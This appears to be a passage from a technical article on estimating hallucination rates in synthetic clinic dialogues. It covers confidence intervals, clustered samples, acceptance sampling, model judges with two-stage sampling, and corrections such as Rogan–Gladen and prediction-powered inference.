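For the *ToolWeave* sample, the choice of formula hardly matters. In the last two rows, the textbook formula gives first a negative lower limit and then a zero-width interval, as if 43 dialogues were enough to know the error rate exactly. The Wilson limits stay plausible in both rows. For very small samples, NIST also describes an exact method based on the binomial distribution. In its example, 4 of 20 items are defective, and even a 90 percent interval runs from 7 to 40 percent.

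The precision of the estimated error rate depends far more on how many calls people label than on the size of the dataset. A random sample of 200 calls is nearly as informative about a million calls as about 10,000.

When annotators find no errors at all, there is a simpler method. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons that a complication they have never seen can still happen. If it has not occurred in *n* patients, its true rate could be as high as 3/*n*, provided *n* is more than 30. This "rule of three" follows from asking which error rate would give a 5 percent chance of a clean sample:

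(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the reviewer of the 43 *EMSDialog* cases had found no errors of some kind, the true rate could still have been as high as about 7 percent. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) explains that the rule is based on a one-sided exact limit. The Wilson limit in the table is higher, at 8.2 percent, because it comes from a two-sided interval. To claim that fewer than 1 percent of calls contain dangerous advice, a developer would need to check about 300 calls and find none that do.

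### Many turns from few dialogues

If annotators label every turn of 100 clinic calls with 20 turns each, the developer gets 2,000 labels. These give a much less precise estimate of the error rate than 2,000 turns from separate calls would, because errors cluster within calls. A model that stops following the patient's record may make several mistakes in one call and none in the next.

The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike the turns of one dialogue are. It is 0 if turns from the same dialogue are no more alike than turns from different ones, and 1 if every turn in a dialogue has the same label. With *m* labelled turns per dialogue, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than for independent turns by a factor called the design effect:

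1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 turns per dialogue and a within-dialogue correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The 2,000 labeled turns are therefore equivalent to about 690 independent turns (2,000 / 2.9), so even this modest correlation reduces the effective sample size by about two-thirds.

*A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples*, published by Statistics Canada, extends the Wilson interval to complex samples by replacing *n* with an adjusted sample size. If 60 of the 2,000 turns are faulty, the error rate is 3 percent. Treating the turns as independent gives an interval of 2.3 to 3.8 percent, and using an adjusted sample size of 690 widens it to 2.0 to 4.6 percent.

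Labelling fewer turns per call, across more calls, makes the estimated error rate more precise. Five turns from each of 400 calls would have a design effect of only 1.4, so the 2,000 labels would give about as much precision as 1,430 independent ones. But this saves less work than it seems to, because an annotator has to read the earlier turns to judge a later one.

Errors can also cluster across dialogues. Rezaie Mianroodi and colleagues wrote five scenarios for each diagnosis, and if the model gets a fact about one drug wrong, it may repeat the error in all five dialogues. A sample of 200 dialogues about 40 diagnoses then contains less information than 200 dialogues about 200 diagnoses. The developer seldom knows the intraclass correlation in advance but can estimate it from a pilot round.

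### Deciding whether to release a dataset

Sometimes the developer only needs to decide whether a batch is good enough, not to estimate its error rate. Factories make such decisions by acceptance sampling. *Attribute Sampling Plans* defines a plan by a sample size *n* and an acceptance number *c*. The inspector accepts the batch if the sample contains at most *c* defective items.

The plan may reject a good batch, which is the producer's risk, or accept a bad one, which is the consumer's risk. For the clinic data, the developer could call a batch good if at most 2 percent of calls are faulty and bad if 6 percent or more are. The table shows how often two plans would accept batches of different quality.

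| True error rate | 200 calls, at most 7 faulty | 50 calls, at most 2 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 92% |
| 6% | 8% | 42% |

Both plans rarely reject a good batch, but the smaller one accepts a bad batch 42 percent of the time. A batch with a 4 percent error rate falls between the developer's definitions of good and bad, and the larger plan accepts it 45 percent of the time.

The developer has to fix the plan before seeing any labels and accept the result. If the developer instead drew a fresh sample after each rejection, for up to five tries in total, a batch with 6 percent faulty calls would pass the larger plan about 35 percent of the time instead of 8 percent.

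A batch that passes with 7 faulty calls out of 200 has an estimated error rate of 3.5 percent, and the upper end of the Wilson interval is 7 percent. A pass should therefore not be reported as a measured error rate of 2 percent.

### Letting a model judge choose what people read

Hallucinations are often rare, so annotators who read a random sample spend most of their time on calls that have none. A model judge can help by flagging the calls most likely to contain them. In this example, the judge screens all 10,000 clinic calls and flags 1,000. People then label a random 200 of the flagged calls and a random 200 of the rest.

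| | Calls | Labelled by people | Faulty | Rate | Estimated faulty calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 600 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 180 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | | 7.8% | 780 |

The overall error rate is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 2, or 7.8 percent. Pooling the labels would give 124 errors out of 400, or 31 percent, about four times too high, because half the sample came from a group that makes up a tenth of the data.

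To find the margin of error, the developer adds up the variance from each stratum:

Σ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ = 0.1² × 0.24/200 + 0.9² × 0.0196/200 ≈ 0.000091

The square root is 0.0096, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 1.9 percentage points. A simple random sample of 400 would have a margin of 2.6 points, and matching the two-stage design would take nearly 800 random calls. The two-stage sample also gives the developer about four times as many faulty calls to study.

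The unflagged calls account for 87 percent of the variance, although annotators found only four errors among them. Each labelled call in that group represents 45 calls, compared with 5 in the flagged group. The best split of 400 labels would therefore be about 112 flagged and 288 unflagged calls, which would reduce the margin to 1.7 points. With only four errors in the unflagged group, the symmetrical margin is also slightly inaccurate. Combining the Wilson limits of the two groups gives a range of about 6.5 to 10.6 percent.

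If the developer now discards every flagged call, the estimated error rate for the remaining 9,000 is 2 percent, with an interval of 0.8 to 5.0 percent.

The same table also shows how accurate the judge is. Its sensitivity, the share of faulty calls it flags, is about 600/780, or 77 percent. Its specificity, the share of sound calls it doesn't flag, is 8,820/9,220, or about 96 percent. Without the weights, its sensitivity would appear to be 97 percent, because it flagged 120 of the 124 faulty calls in the sample.

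### Correcting the judge's count

The judge flagged 10 percent of the calls, but 7.8 percent is a better estimate of the error rate. When errors are rare, the share of calls a judge flags tends to exceed the true error rate, because there are many sound calls it can flag by mistake. If only 2 percent of calls were faulty, a judge that correctly classified 90 percent of the faulty calls and 90 percent of the sound ones would flag 11.6 percent of all calls.

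Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for medical screening tests. If θ is the true error rate, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *f* its false-alarm rate (1 minus the specificity), the share of calls it flags is

p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction, in the form that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses for failure rates:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

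For the clinic judge, this is (0.100 − 0.043) / (0.769 − 0.043), or 7.8 percent. The formula works only if the judge does better than chance, because the denominator is zero when the judge flags faulty and sound calls equally often.

The judge's sensitivity and specificity are also estimates, and often rough ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers' remarks on a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The 95 percent Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 77 to 93 percent. To account for this uncertainty, the study repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity. It also resampled whole papers each time, because remarks about the same paper are not independent.

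Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the judge's average over all items and adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's on the items that people labelled. Suppose people label a simple random sample of 400 clinic calls and find 34 faulty (8.5 percent), while the judge flags 44 (11 percent). The average difference is −2.5 points. The judge flagged 10 percent of the whole dataset, so the estimate is 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 percent. This is lower than the human figure because, by chance, the judge flagged a slightly larger share of the sample than of the dataset.

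*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduces the method and proves that its intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. A bad judge widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate.

A refined version, PPI++, adds a weight λ that controls how much the judge counts:

θ = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the dataset − judge's rate in the sample)

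When λ is 0, the judge has no effect on the estimate, and when λ is 1, the formula gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that with a suitable λ its variance is guaranteed to be no larger than that of an estimate from the human labels alone. For the clinic judge, the best λ is about 0.58, which gives an estimate of 7.9 percent.

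### How much a correction gains

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each of these estimates. For the clinic judge with 400 human labels, its formulas give the following margins. The last row repeats the two-stage design.

| Method | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 2.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 3.1 |
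| Prediction-powered inference | 2.4 |
| PPI++ | 2.0 |
| Two-stage sample, weighted | 1.9 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction gives a worse estimate than ignoring the judge. It removes the bias, but dividing by *s* − *f* magnifies every random error in the inputs. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and their simulations show the same.

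Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, also tested when it beats human labels alone. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, none of the seven LLM judges they tried was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. To beat human labels alone, the correction needs a more accurate judge when errors are rare. If a judge is equally accurate on faulty and sound calls, it needs to be right about 85 percent of the time when half the calls are faulty, and about 94 percent of the time when 7.8 percent are.

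Even PPI++ gains little from a judge whose labels correlate only weakly with people's. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared model judges with workers' ratings of AI output for occupational tasks. When the judges' predictions were added to a small set of human ratings, the bias was small, at most 0.013. But the estimates typically varied as much as those from human ratings alone, and the intervals were wider at every sample size. The judges' scores explained at most 8.5 percent of the variation in individual ratings, so they added little information.

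The two-stage sample looks like the best option for a developer who has no human labels yet, because it is simple and had the smallest margin of error for the clinic judge. PPI++ is more useful when a random sample already has human labels, or when the judge gives a score instead of a yes or no.

### When the labelled calls are not a random sample

The corrections fail badly if the labelled calls are a biased selection and nobody reweights them. In the two-stage sample, the judge flagged 50 percent of the 400 labelled calls and people found 31 percent faulty, a difference of −19 points. Adding this to the judge's 10 percent for the whole dataset gives an error rate of −9 percent. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives −28 percent if the sensitivity and specificity come from the unweighted sample. With the proper weights, both methods again give 7.8 percent. A milder bias would be harder to notice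 because the wrong error rate would be believable.

The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage when developers reuse labels from an earlier release. Suppose 20 percent of the calls in the old release were faulty, and the judge is equally sensitive and specific on the old and new calls. It would have flagged 18.9 percent of the old calls, which is 1.1 points too low. Prediction-powered inference would add those 1.1 points to the 10 percent flagged in the new release and estimate 11.1 percent, while Rogan–Gladen would still estimate 7.8 percent. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason, and their simulations show the same pattern.

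The advantage depends on the judge being equally accurate on both sets, which is a strong assumption. A new prompt may produce subtler errors that the judge misses more often. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the assumption with two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, that answered exam questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen on biology questions, but it appeared 12.7 points less accurate in one judge's raw labels. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used one set of judge error rates for both models widened that apparent gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

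This happened because the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler measures this ability with Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

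A developer who compares scenario-first with direct generation could make the same mistake. The judge might find errors more easily in one method's dialogues, perhaps because it can check them against a scenario. If so, human labels from that method cannot correct the judge's error count for the other. Each method needs its own random sample of human labels. Fiedler also recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low.

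### Whether a judge can replace an annotator

A developer might want the judge to do some of the annotators' work. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether this is justified. The test needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that all of them label.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time. Say Anna, Ben and Carla have labelled the same clinic calls, and the test leaves out Anna. For each call, a program compares how often the judge's label and Anna's label match Ben's and Carla's. Whichever matches more often scores a point, and a tie gives both a point. The judge beats Anna if a statistical test shows that its share of points is higher than hers minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators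 and 0.2 for experts. The developer repeats this for Ben and Carla, adjusts for multiple tests, and may use the judge if it beats at least half the annotators.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt. Results also varied within datasets. When describing images of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape.

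The basic test can pass a judge that misses every error when errors are rare. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla agree perfectly that 12 of 200 calls contain a hallucination, and the judge labels every call faithful. The judge ties with each annotator on 188 calls and loses on 12, so it trails by 0.06. That is below the allowance of 0.1 by a statistically significant margin, so the judge passes. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, which a developer with hallucination data should use.

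*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that also works when different people label different items. The test repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each and replaces one with the judge's. The judge passes if the replacement raises disagreement, measured as 1 minus Krippendorff's alpha, by no more than 10 percent after allowing for sampling error. The judge that marks everything faithful would fail, because replacing one label per call would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.48.

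Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. About 100 items were often enough, though yes/no labels and few annotators per item require more. On one dataset of small photographs with known correct labels, eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the annotators passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

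They advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, since a judge can pass simply because the people agree on so little. The two annotators of the 200 clinic calls had an alpha of 0.29, just above this limit. A judge that passed on these calls would have matched annotators who confirmed only a third of each other's flags.

Neither test estimates an error rate. A judge as good as a typical annotator can still flag correct calls as faulty, so its count of faulty calls needs the same correction as before.

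### Errors that people and judges share

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth, but annotators make mistakes too. In the two-stage sample, even a few mistakes among the unflagged calls can change the estimate substantially, because each sampled unflagged call stands for 45 calls. If annotators wrongly marked 1 percent of the sound calls as faulty, about two of the four errors they found in unflagged calls would be false alarms, and removing them would lower the estimated rate from 7.8 to 6.9 percent. Two mistakes among the flagged calls would change it by only 0.1 percentage points. The adjudicator should therefore start with the errors found in unflagged calls, and also reread some of the unflagged calls that annotators passed, because a missed hallucination there changes the estimate just as much.

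If the annotators and the judge share a mistake, such as not knowing that amoxicillin is a penicillin, a larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong rate. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that bias shared by people and the model limits every test based on human annotations.

Developers sometimes skip the human labels and check one model judge against another. Agreement between the two doesn't show that either is accurate, because models often learn from similar text and may share preferences. In the *EMSDialog* comparison, model judges greatly overrated how natural *NoteChat*'s dialogues were, so agreement between them would have made inflated ratings look reliable.
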